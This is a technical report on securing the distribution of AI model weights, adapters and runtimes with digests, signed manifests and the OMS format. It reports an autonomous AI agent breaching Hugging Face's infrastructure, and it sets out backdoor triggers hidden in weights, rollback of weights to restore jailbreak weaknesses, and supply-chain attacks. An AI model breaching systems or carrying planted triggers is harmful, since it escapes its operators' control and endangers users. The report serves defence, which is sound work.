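# Securing the distribution of model weights, adapters and inference runtimes

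## What is shipped, and what a signature proves

Once trained, an AI model is a set of files that must reach the machine that will run them, along with software that can load them. Securing distribution means making sure that the right files arrive and that they are current. Software vendors have faced the same problem for decades with operating-system and application updates, and much of what they learned applies here. Theft of weights is a separate problem that calls for different defences.

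The publisher makes and signs a release, the distributor stores and serves it, and the client is the machine that downloads and runs it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the work the same way but uses "producer" for publisher and "consumer" for client.

### The parts of a release

Weights, the numbers produced by training, make up nearly all of a release's size. Publishers split them into files called shards. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the large end. A copy on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. Of these, 96 are shards, most of them around 17 gigabytes. A small model is about a hundredth of that total size. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on long-context language models, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at four shards and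 15.2 gigabytes. Shards are usually stored in the safetensors format. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which model descends from which, describes how each safetensors file starts with a header giving the name, number type, shape and position of every block of numbers.

The shards come with files thousands or even millions of times smaller, and the model will not work without them. The configuration, 7 kilobytes for Kimi K3, describes the model's structure so that the loading software can arrange the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls it a "mandatory structural blueprint". The tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens and gives each one a number. Its file is 6.37 megabytes in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-FP8-4layer*, uploaded by the Hugging Face user Pinaster.

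The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate one speaker from another. Moonshot AI shipped Kimi K3 with the prompt format in a Python file and no template in the usual form, according to a contributor on the *Kimi-K3* discussion page. Serving software that relies on templates therefore had none to use. Within hours a third party posted one, but the contributor found that its output differed from the official format in every conversation that gave the model tools to call.

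Many clients also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how one particular base model behaves. The common type, LoRA, leaves each large matrix of the base model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a thin side (the "rank") of 16, the adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. With four such matrices in each of 32 layers, a plausible setup for a model with seven billion parameters, the adapter comes to 34 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the base model is around 15 gigabytes. Anyone who wants to change what the model does can therefore replace the adapter, which is a far smaller file.

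Quantized copies store the same weights in fewer bits so that they fit on cheaper machines. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B that *modelDNA* examined is 4.4 gigabytes. Often someone other than the original publisher makes these copies. For example, DeepSeek made V4-Flash, the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo (known as antirez) quantized it into files of 81 and 91 gigabytes, and a third party mirrors his files for users in China, according to 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's figures from summer 2026, reported that Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, was the third-largest source of derived models on the hub.

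The files in a release can also change after publication. In the file list of Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501*, the 47-gigabyte weights file dates from around the first upload, but a contributor changed a parameter file about six months later. The repository name and the weights stayed the same, but clients that downloaded before and after the edit have different releases.

### The runtime

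The inference runtime is the software that loads the weights and produces outputs. It consists of a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, along with its libraries, its container and the drivers underneath. The container in NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.01* contains vLLM 0.11.1, PyTorch, Transformers, FlashAttention, FlashInfer and NVIDIA's CUDA software, and it needs a compatible driver on the host machine. NVIDIA's public catalogue lists a runtime container from July 2026 at 9.4 gigabytes compressed for one processor type and 9.7 for another. Both versions are more than twice the size of the weights in NVIDIA's *Mistral-7B Chat Int4*, which take up 3.93 gigabytes.

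Runtimes also change faster than weights. The same catalogue shows three builds of that container between 2 June and 6 July 2026. Not every runtime can serve every model. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a set of instructions for serving that model, lists vLLM 0.20.0 as the minimum version, so the 26.01 container is too old for it. In this report, a release therefore includes a stated runtime version as well as the model's own files.

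### Two routes to the client

On the public route, a publisher uploads a model to a hub and strangers download it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. By 1 December there were more than 3 million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, traced some 505,000 language models on the hub to about 90,000 contributors, and found about 169,000 applications on GitHub whose code imports models from it. In their survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them, only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the reusers trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with a route on which people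 ordinarily download quantized copies of fine-tuned models.

The internal route, from a company's training cluster to its own serving machines, is shorter, but someone still has to convert the checkpoints from the training software's format before serving. An example in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* uses two server nodes to export a model from a training format into 46 safetensors shards. The export writes new files, so a fingerprint of the checkpoint can't be used to check them.

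Insiders are the main worry here. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible because a malicious insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Mihai Maruseac of OpenAI, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation, said on the foundation's podcast that this kind of sabotage has already happened, when interns compromised a checkpoint from other interns' training job and the job restarted from the damaged file.

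Outside software also gets onto the internal route. On the Phabricator task tracker of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, an engineer proposed using an outside vLLM image on Wikimedia's own serving platform because building and maintaining the packages in-house had become too much work.

| Step | Who controls it on the public route | Who controls it inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weights | The lab that publishes the model | The training team |
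| Converting or quantizing | The lab, or any volunteer | A release team |
| Storing and serving the files | The hub, plus any mirrors and content networks | Administrators of the internal file store |
| Supplying the runtime | Open-source projects and chip makers | Often the same outside projects, with an internal team that approves or rebuilds their images |
| Choosing what to load | Each client, alone | The team that runs the serving machines |

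The last row matters most for what follows. A company can tell all its machines which signer to trust and which version to run, but a publisher on a hub cannot do either because it does not know who its clients are.

### Digests, signatures and the records around them

The remaining examples use an invented release consisting of weights version 7, adapter version 3 and runtime version 12. The publisher tested these together with the configuration, tokenizer and chat template that go with weights 7. The publisher properly signed each of the previous versions (weights 6, adapter 2 and runtime 11) when it was released.

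A **digest** is a short fingerprint of a file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. Hugging Face's *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors* shows a digest beginning e23d53ee for a 4.86-gigabyte shard. The software behind *ASCENT* recomputes each shard's digest before loading and stops if it differs from the one on record.

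Comparing digests shows only whether files contain the same bytes. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization, reports that the tokenizer files in 146 public repositories match one of eleven reference files by SHA-256. Another 48 repositories ship files that describe the same tokenizer in different bytes, so their digests do not match. The choice of hash function also matters. Mistral AI's *Model weights* gives an MD5 digest for one of its downloads. MD5 will catch a damaged download, but people have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 digest.

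Whoever can replace a file on a hub may also be able to replace the digest shown beside it. A **public-key signature** makes such a replacement detectable. The publisher signs the file's bytes with a private key, which only the publisher holds, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If the publisher signs weights 7 and the hub alters one shard, the check fails, and the hub cannot make a new signature that passes.

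The client still has to know whose public key it has. A **certificate** is a statement, signed by an authority the client already trusts, that a key belongs to a certain name. In keyless signing, as in the open-source project Sigstore, the certificate ties a fresh key to a login, such as the account of the engineer who released weights 7. The certificate lasts only minutes, so nobody has to guard a key for years.

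A **manifest** is a list of files with their digests. For the invented release, it would list every shard of weights 7, the configuration, the tokenizer, the template and adapter 3, and the publisher would sign that one list. CoSAI recommends this over signing each file separately, which would make clients fetch and check many signatures and would let the parts get out of sync. OMS, the format CoSAI favours, also signs a single manifest.

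An **attestation** is a signed statement about an artifact. Maruseac's example is a statement that model B came from quantizing model A. CoSAI also has in mind claims about how a process built a model, or what score a model reached on a test. (Remote attestation, despite the name, is something else: a hardware-signed report of the software a machine has loaded.)

A **transparency log** is an append-only public record of signing events. It helps publishers detect signatures made with a stolen login, though it cannot prevent them. If clients accept only signatures that appear in the log, a thief has to leave an entry there, and a publisher who watches the log will find a signature on "weights 8" that none of its staff made.

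### What a valid signature proves

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key, or of a particular login, signed exactly these bytes. The client therefore doesn't need to trust the mirrors or hard drives the files passed through.

CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is true if the client checks the signature. (A "Signed" label or "verified" badge on a hub's page is only the hub's claim that a signature exists or that the hub has checked it.) But a distributor also chooses which files to send. The signature on weights 6 stays valid after weights 7 is released, so a hub that keeps serving weights 6 will pass every signature check. A hub that serves weights 7 with adapter 2 will also pass if the publisher signed the two separately. Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks exploit the fact that these signatures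 don't show whether files are current or belong together.

A signature also doesn't prove that the signer is honest, or even the right one. Maruseac notes that several accounts on Hugging Face offer "Llama" models. One belongs to Meta, the real publisher, and others belong to security researchers showing that a familiar name is not enough. Any of them could sign an upload, and the signature would verify under that account's name. CoSAI therefore has the client decide which identities it trusts before it checks the signature. The client needs to confirm that the signer is the one it expected, and even that signer may have lost its key or have a bad employee.

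### Why nobody can read malice off the weights

Reviewers can fall back on reading source code. They miss things, but a malicious function is at some line, and a reviewer who finds it can show it to others. Reviewers can't do this with weights. Kimi K3 is 2.8 trillion numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone, and its behaviour comes from all of them working together. In Maruseac's view, nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights, and users find out only by running it.

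Scanners catch malicious code packaged with the weights. Pickle, an older Python file format, can run code as soon as a client loads it, and CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a sensible local policy. Neither measure stops harmful behaviour that someone trained into the weights.

Running a model may not reveal that it has been tampered with. Suppose an attacker has trained it to misbehave only when a particular sequence of five tokens appears. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10²⁶ such sequences, and testing them all at a billion per second would take over three billion years. Researchers have used more efficient searches to find planted triggers in test models, but failing to find a trigger does not prove that a model has none.

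Comparing weights with a known original tests only whether one model descends from the other. *modelDNA* scored the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B at 0.998 against its true parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, which is good evidence of descent. But a copy with a small malicious change would probably score close to its parent too. Maruseac instead proposes a chain of custody, in which the digest is taken during or immediately after training, signed, and checked again when the model is used.

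## Which software-update attacks apply to models, adapters and runtimes

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers studying how Linux machines update themselves worked out most of the attacks that get past a valid signature. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) argued that an update system has to authenticate three classes of information: content, timeliness and repository state. Content means the files themselves, and leaving it unprotected lets in malicious software. Timeliness means whether anything newer is available. A client that can't verify this is open to freeze attacks. Repository state means the set of files on offer at one moment, without which a client can end up with files that never existed together.

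Under their strict test, an attacker succeeds if the client installs anything other than the latest version or keeps an older one. An attacker who blocks updates also wants the client not to notice. Keeping a machine on version 6 of the weights after version 7 is released therefore counts as a successful attack, even if everything installed has a genuine signature. The client doesn't have to receive every update, but it has to notice when it can't update. The specification for TUF (The Update Framework, the design that came out of this work) accepts that someone who controls the connection can always cut it.

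A mirror can keep clients on insecure software without having a signing key. In a freeze attack, it keeps sending an old file list that is still correctly signed, so clients don't learn about newer versions. *Attacks on Package Managers*, by Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, gives the example of a mirror that withholds a fix for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. All ten were open to freeze attacks, including the ones that checked signatures. To test whether an attacker could run an official mirror, the researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, rented a server for $200 a month and offered it to five Linux distributions. All five accepted, and the mirrors' visitors included military and government computers.

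What an attacker could do depended on what the publisher had signed. Portage, one of the ten package managers, used a separate signed file for each version of each package, so a malicious mirror could offer any combination of old and new versions. APT, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu, used one signed top-level file that covered everything. A malicious mirror could still send an old set of packages, but only a set that had been available at the same time. Model publishers face the same choice between signing each file and signing a whole release.

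### Who is in a position to attack

*Sentry* (2025), a paper on checking models as they load, considers attackers on the network, at the hub and on the user's own storage. Encrypted connections now keep out most network attackers, provided the client checks the server's certificate, but they do not protect against a malicious distributor.

Inside a company, the storage system takes the place of the hub. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this arrangement in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on clusters of machines. In the usual setup, a helper program downloads the model each time a server starts. It requests the model by a name whose contents can change, and it does not verify the bytes it receives. Anyone who controls the storage bucket can therefore choose what the server runs.

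A compromised hub is also a realistic threat. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways in and how the agent moved between internal systems. Such an intrusion doesn't prove that anyone altered a hosted model, but it means clients shouldn't assume the hub is trustworthy.

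An insider with access to storage can do whatever a malicious hub can. An insider who can also sign files, or change them before someone else signs them, can do everything on the list below.

### Attacks on content

TUF's *Security* page lists ten attacks. The simplest is **arbitrary installation**, in which the client accepts any file the attacker supplies. Malicious weights or adapters could contain a hidden trigger. A malicious runtime is worse because it can access every prompt, every output and often the rest of the machine. Weights don't normally give an attacker that access unless code comes with them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and uploads the result as an improved version. Once a client has saved that copy, loading it again can run the code offline.

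Attackers put malicious models on hubs, but counts of them vary widely. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The main campaign, Mir2k, made its chat template malicious only after upload. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites 91 malicious models found in three months of monitoring. It also cites a scan of 1.41 million repositories by the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, nearly 4% of those scanned. These flags include files that are only suspicious, so they are not a count of confirmed attacks.

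In most of the confirmed cases, attackers seem to have published under their own accounts, where they could have signed the uploads themselves, rather than tampered with someone else's release. The sabotaged checkpoint that Maruseac described is a better example of tampering, but the sabotage happened before there was anything to sign.

**Wrong software** means a file that is not the one the client wanted, even if the file is trusted. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a crude version, in which repositories used the name of the Chinese model Qwen2 but ran a cryptocurrency miner. One of the most popular fakes contained no model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a less visible version. When a Hugging Face account disappears, someone else can register its name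 and recreate the old path, and software that fetches the model by name will then get the new account's files.

Signatures stop both attacks if the client requires a particular signer but, as Kliukovkin points out, they don't stop a distributor from swapping two models by the same signer. A lab might use one identity to sign a chat model and the base model it was built from, which has had no safety training. A client that requested the chat model and received the base model would still find a valid signature from the right lab. Similarly, a hosting company could give one customer's machine another customer's adapter, or a distributor could supply a debugging build of a runtime in place of the production one. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models are made, also describes a hub that displays a model with another model's signature. Verifying the signature would expose the mismatch,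 so this attack works only on clients that check that a signature is present without verifying it.

In an **extraneous dependencies** attack, the client gets what it requested plus software it didn't need. Two of the package managers in the 2008 study, YUM and urpmi, never compared the dependency list they downloaded first with the one inside the signed package. A mirror could therefore list a vulnerable package as a dependency of any other package. Runtimes are exposed to the same attack because they depend on many libraries. Some models also need custom code or extra Python packages, and an adapter's configuration file usually names its base model. Common loading software can read that name and fetch the model, so an attacker who can edit one line of an unsigned configuration file can change which base model the client downloads.

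**Key compromise** makes the other content attacks easy because the attacker can produce a new "weights 8" that passes every check. Samuel and colleagues consider a key compromised if an attacker can get arbitrary files signed with it, even if the key never leaves its hardware. They give the example of Red Hat, where an intruder signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, in 2008. Red Hat believed the key was safe because extracting it required physical access to the machine, but clients had no secure way to learn that they should reject those packages. Keyless signing can be compromised in the same way, since anyone who takes over the login or automated job that signs models can sign any file. Publishers often sign weights, adapters and runtimes with different identities, so stealing one identity may expose only part of a release.

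### Attacks on timeliness

In a **rollback attack**, a distributor without a key sends version 6 of the weights to a client that has, or should have, version 7. This restores any weakness the publisher fixed between the two versions, such as vulnerability to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). Sending version 2 of the adapter can have the same effect if the publisher delivered the fix as an adapter. Sending version 11 of the runtime is more useful to the attacker because it may contain a published flaw for which working attack code exists.

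A **freeze attack** takes even less effort, because the distributor only has to keep sending an old response for the client to treat its installed version as current. If the publisher releases runtime 13 to close a security hole, a client that is offered only runtime 12 stays vulnerable until the freeze ends. A freeze can also hold back new weights and adapters, although the client may miss only a modest improvement. TUF lists a separate attack in which a malicious mirror stops a client from getting updates from honest mirrors, but the effect on the client is much the same.

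Kliukovkin writes that anyone who controls storage could replace a signed model with an older signed revision, and he leaves freshness as an open question in his proposed checks for KServe. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an attacker rolling back or freezing model weights. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the victim would have a correctly signed model that behaves just as it did last month.

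A **fast-forward attack** exploits a client's protection against rollback. The attacker raises the recorded version number so far that the client rejects every genuine update as old. This requires ordered versions. Hugging Face identifies revisions by commit hashes, which have no order, so there is no number to raise. *TensorFlow-Serving* (Olston, Fiedel and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's serving software, which watches a folder and by default loads the version with the largest number. An attacker who can write to that folder could add an old model as version 999,999,999. The server would load it and then ignore versions 8, 9 and 10 when they arrived. This attack is an inference from the design, and nobody seems to have reported one. It would combine a rollback with a freeze, and it would also work for adapters in the same kind of folder. A runtime installer that always takes the highest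 version number has the same weakness.

Commit hashes on hubs have no inherent order, so a client given only the hashes of weights 6 and weights 7 can't tell which is newer. It has to get the history from the hub, which may be the attacker in a rollback attack.

### Attacks on the set, and on the client itself

A **mix-and-match** attack combines files that the repository never offered together. For example, a malicious hub might send weights 6 with adapter 3, each with its own valid signature, although the adapter holds a correction trained for weights 7. If W₆ and W₇ are the same matrix in the two versions of the weights, and BA is the product of the adapter's two thin matrices, the publisher tested W₇ + BA but the client runs W₆ + BA. The shapes match, so the software loads the files without an error and runs a model that nobody has tested. With runtimes, the attacker can pair a current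 server program with an old library, as in mix-and-match attacks on ordinary package managers.

An attacker who can only combine genuine parts has less control than one who can supply their own file. Many combinations will crash, produce nonsense or behave almost normally. But an attacker with copies of the parts can test combinations in private and serve the most harmful one.

In an **endless data** attack, the attacker answers a download request with a stream that never stops, until the disk or memory is full. The attack works even if the client never accepts the file. In a 2008 study, YUM received an index file of unlimited size, which filled the disk. YUM then exited without printing an error and left the file there. A fixed size limit easily protects downloads of small files such as adapters. Weights are harder to protect, because a client that allows a download as large as the 1.56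 terabytes of Kimi K3 will also allow a terabyte of junk. Runtime containers fall somewhere in between. Legitimate files can cause the same problem. When Kliukovkin served a 140-gigabyte model, the helper program ran out of memory and the system killed it repeatedly, until he raised its limit fourfold. Operators who loosen limits to fit large models also leave more room for this attack.

Every row of the table except the first assumes that clients check signatures. "Distributor" includes hubs, mirrors and insiders with access to storage. If the connection is not properly encrypted, an attacker on the network can do what a distributor can.

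| Attack | Weights | Adapters | Runtimes | Who could do it | Seen on AI artifacts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary installation | Hidden trigger, or malware packed with the model | Changed behaviour from a small file | Attacker's code on the machine | Any distributor, if the client checks no signature; an insider before signing | Yes, mostly as malicious uploads |
| Wrong software | Lookalike, or another model by the same signer | Another customer's adapter | Debugging build | Distributor; anyone who can register a suitable name | Lookalikes yes; swaps within one signer inferred |
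| Extraneous dependencies | Unwanted code or packages | A different base model | Extra vulnerable library | Distributor, if the dependency list is unsigned | Inferred |
| Key compromise | False "weights 8" | False "adapter 4" | False "runtime 13" | Insider, or thief of a key or login | Inferred |
| Rollback | Old weakness returns | Old behaviour returns | Published flaw returns | Distributor | Inferred; no public case for weights |
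| Freeze | Client misses an improvement | Client misses a correction | Client misses a security fix | Distributor | Inferred; no public case for weights |
| Fast-forward | Server ignores later versions | Same, where versions have numbers | Installer ignores later versions | Anyone who can write to the version folder or sign version records | Inferred |
| Mix-and-match | Untested combination with other parts | Correction applied to the wrong base | Old library under a new server | Distributor, if parts have separate signatures | Inferred |
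| Endless data | Full disk, hidden by normal size | Full disk, easy to limit | Full disk | Distributor | Inferred |

### Where models differ from ordinary software

An inference runtime is ordinary software, so every attack in the table applies to it with the usual consequences. Attackers have already compromised packages of the kind that runtimes depend on. A fix also tends to reveal the flaw it corrects, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. An attacker who can choose what to roll back will therefore usually gain most by choosing the runtime, since an older version can bring back a known flaw.

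Rolling a model back to older weights helps an attacker who gets only a few attempts much more than one who can keep trying. A software patch normally removes a flaw, while new weights are more likely to reduce how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a jailbreak works in 30% of attempts on version 6 of the weights and in 5% on version 7. If attempts are independent, an attacker who gets five tries has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once against version 6 and a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) against version 7. With fifty tries, the chance is 92% even against version 7.

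Newer weights aren't better on every input either. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) examines updates that raise a model's average accuracy but get some inputs wrong that the old model got right. The paper shows that the same happens with robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. So the assumption that the latest version is the safest is only roughly true for weights.

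Operators also routinely go back to earlier models. In Olston and colleagues' system, an operator who finds a flaw in the current model can tell the server to load a specific older version, then return to a newer one once the problem is fixed. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a guardrail, a system that detects and blocks attacks on language models, which keeps several versions deployed at once, partly to make rollback simple. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined machine-learning systems with millions of users and found old models running beside new ones because other software still depended on the old models' outputs, so known weaknesses persisted for long periods.

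Operators roll back both models and ordinary software. A security team can usually name the flaw that makes an old runtime unacceptable, but whether an old model is the right choice may change from week to week. A rule that clients must never accept older weights would therefore block legitimate rollbacks. The client instead needs to verify that someone with authority ordered the change.

In some cases, though, old weights are as dangerous as old code. If the publisher replaced weights 6 because it discovered a backdoor in them, a rollback restores the backdoor. Makers of guardrail models update them in response to new attacks, so a guardrail that stops receiving updates misses any attacks invented since. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training models on private data inside trusted hardware, includes rollback protection. It saves the model together with a privacy budget, which limits how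 much the system may reveal about the data. Without the protection, an operator could restore an old copy and regain budget that the system had already spent.

Many of the machines that serve models also keep no record of what they ran before. TUF defines a rollback attack as giving a client older files than those it has already seen. Most package managers in 2008 refused to downgrade installed software, so replaying old packages worked only on new installations. In the KServe setup that Kliukovkin describes, every start is a new installation because the server begins with an empty disk and downloads the whole model again. A malicious distributor can therefore try to supply old weights whenever the cluster adds a server, and the company could end up with weights 6 on some machines and weights 7 on others.

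A client that pins a model to an exact commit on a hub always gets the same bytes. Nobody can replace them silently, but the client won't get any fixes either, so a freeze attack would add nothing. Pinning seems to be rare in public code, however. *Silent Injection* (Hinds and Kammel) scanned 1,668 GitHub repositories that use Hugging Face's libraries and rated 1,618 unsafe because they load versions that can change, 48 partly safe and only two safe. Its standard is strict, since even a tag such as "v1.0.0" counts as unsafe because it can move, and companies may well pin more often in production. Still, most of these projects have the opposite problem to a freeze, since they will load a malicious version the next time they fetch the model if an attacker takes over the publisher's account.

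Mix-and-match is the one attack that is clearly broader for models than for most software. The invented release has six parts: weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template, adapter and runtime. If a client would accept either of two signed versions of each part, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, 62 of which the publisher never released together. With three versions of each part, the publisher never released 726 of the 729 combinations. If the publisher signed each shard of the weights separately, an attacker could also mix shards, and two versions of one model may be similar enough that the mixture still produces fluent text.

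Ordinary software packages normally declare which versions of other packages they need, and programs often fail when a function they expect is missing. But the software that loads weights mostly checks names and shapes, which tend to stay the same between versions. Clients also combine parts from different publishers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a modern deployment may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while it is running, and that current checks concentrate on the model file alone. When the base model comes from one company, the adapter from another and the runtime from an open-source project, there may be no publisher that has tested the whole set and could therefore sign it.

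## Listing, hashing and signing the files of a release

A publisher that has tested a whole release can sign it as one unit. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a file format for such signatures, and an open-source Python library called model-signing writes and checks them. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the library's first stable version in April 2025. The group later turned the format into a separate specification so that developers could write compatible tools in Go, C++ or Rust.

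### The procedure

1. Fix the file set. The publisher puts the files in one folder and stops editing them. For the invented release, the folder holds everything except the runtime, which usually comes as a separate container. The publisher can add a small file stating the digest of runtime 12. The library refuses symbolic links by default, since a link can point to a file outside the folder. Git can also leave small placeholders where the weights should be, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to fetch the real files before checking anything.

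2. Hash the files. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* lists SHA-256 as the default function, with BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives. Several workers can hash different files at once. The library can also cut each file into blocks of 1 GB and hash those in parallel, which makes the manifest longer. (It calls the blocks "shards", but they have nothing to do with the shards that publishers split weights into.)

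3. Write the manifest in canonical form, so that the same files always give the same result. The library also hashes all the file digests together into one root digest, a design that Maruseac added in 2024. If d₁ to dₙ are the file digests in a fixed order, the root is SHA-256(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ), where ‖ means joining end to end. Changing one byte of any file changes the root, so other documents can refer to the entire model by this one number.

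4. Sign the manifest. This takes almost no time because the manifest is small. At about 150 bytes per entry, the 118 files of Kimi K3 need less than 20 kilobytes.

5. Publish the signature as a separate file, by default model.sig, next to the model. CoSAI prefers such a detached signature because putting it inside the model would mean changing every model format. The signature file stays out of its own manifest, since it can't contain its own digest.

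6. Verify. The client first decides which signer it expects. It checks that this signer made the signature, extracts the signed list, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the two lists.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a test on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. The tester signed the model and verified it successfully, then deleted the configuration file and ran the check again. The second check failed with a signature mismatch, although the weights were intact.

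### Inside an OMS signature

OMS nests three existing formats inside one another. A keyless signature for the invented release would look roughly like the example below. The values are shortened, and the payload is shown decoded, though the real file stores it as encoded text.

```
{
  "mediaType": "(Sigstore bundle, version)",
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": "(who signed)",
    "tlogEntries": ["(log entry and proof)"]
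  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "signatures": [{"sig": "MEUCIQ..."}],
    "payload": {
      "_type": "(in-toto Statement, v1)",
      "subject": [
        {"name": "release-7", "digest": {"sha256": "91c4..."}}
      ],
      "predicateType": "(model signature, v1.0)",
      "predicate": {
        "serialization": {"method": "files",
                          "hash_type": "sha256",
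                          "ignore_paths": [".git"]},
        "resources": [
          {"name": "config.json", "digest": "07fa..."},
          {"name": "chat_template.jinja", "digest": "c2d8..."},
          {"name": "adapter-3.safetensors", "digest": "5be0..."}
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The innermost layer is a statement in the format of in-toto, an open standard for signed claims about software. The statement's subject is the thing the claim is about, and its predicate is the claim. In OMS, the subject contains the root digest, and the predicate lists the files and records how the library hashed them. The readme in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes each file as a separate subject, which seems to be left over from an earlier layout. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a subject matches purely by digest. The name "release-7" is therefore just a label, and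 a client that needs this exact release should compare the root digest with one it already trusts.

A signing envelope, in a format called DSSE, holds the statement, a label for its content type, and the signature. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a tutorial by hsiangjenli, quotes the code for this step. The library combines the type and the statement into one string and signs that string, so an attacker can't relabel the same bytes as another kind of document.

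The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a client needs to check the signature. According to Red Hat, this is a public key or a certificate chain for the traditional methods. For keyless signing, it is the short-lived certificate and the details of the log entry, including a timestamp and proof that the entry is in the log. The library uses the bundle format for every method, even when signing doesn't involve Sigstore's servers.

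Anyone can make a bundle, so a client gains nothing by trusting whatever key it finds inside. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the library can sign without any settings, but verification has no sensible default, so the user has to supply the expected key, certificate or identity.

### Why one manifest is better than many signatures

Signing each file separately does not record which files belong to the release. If an attacker deletes the chat template, every remaining signature is still valid, and the runtime may fall back on a generic template. A client that checks a manifest would detect the missing file. Separate signatures also allow the mix-and-match attacks described earlier.

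A publisher could instead treat the whole folder as one large file and sign its digest, as Linux distributions do with installation images. The signature then covers the whole set, but a client has to download and hash every file to check any one of them. With a manifest, a client can check just the files it uses. CoSAI gives the example of a hub that offers the same model in both safetensors and pickle files, when each client needs only one of the two formats.

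Red Hat also objects that signing one large file means re-signing everything after a small edit. With a manifest, editing Kimi K3's 7-kilobyte configuration changes only one of the 118 digests, but the publisher still has to sign the new manifest. This is desirable because clients should be able to tell the edited release from the original. But a manifest covers only one folder, so an attacker can still combine a base model and an adapter that have separate manifests.

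### What hashing costs

Hashing is the slowest part of both signing and verifying, and the time grows with the size of the model. It depends on the slower of two things, the workers and the storage:

time = size ÷ min(workers × speed of one worker, speed of storage)

Suppose one worker hashes 2 GB per second, an illustrative figure. One worker then takes 500 seconds to hash a terabyte, and sixteen take about 31 seconds if the storage can supply 32 GB per second, which many systems can't. A network link of 100 gigabits per second carries at most 12.5 GB per second, so hashing a terabyte over it takes at least 80 seconds however many workers there are. On a spinning hard disk, parallel reading can slow hashing down, and Sigstore suggests trying a single worker there when using BLAKE3.

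Whether to cut files into blocks depends on how the publisher has split the weights. By default, one worker hashes a whole file. At the same illustrative speed, Mistral Small's 47 GB weights file would take one worker about 24 seconds, with fifteen others idle. If the file were cut into 1 GB blocks, sixteen workers would finish it in about 1.5 seconds. Kimi K3 gains almost nothing from blocks, because its 96 shards already divide evenly among sixteen workers and take about 49 seconds either way. Blocks would also lengthen its manifest from 118 entries to more than 1,600.

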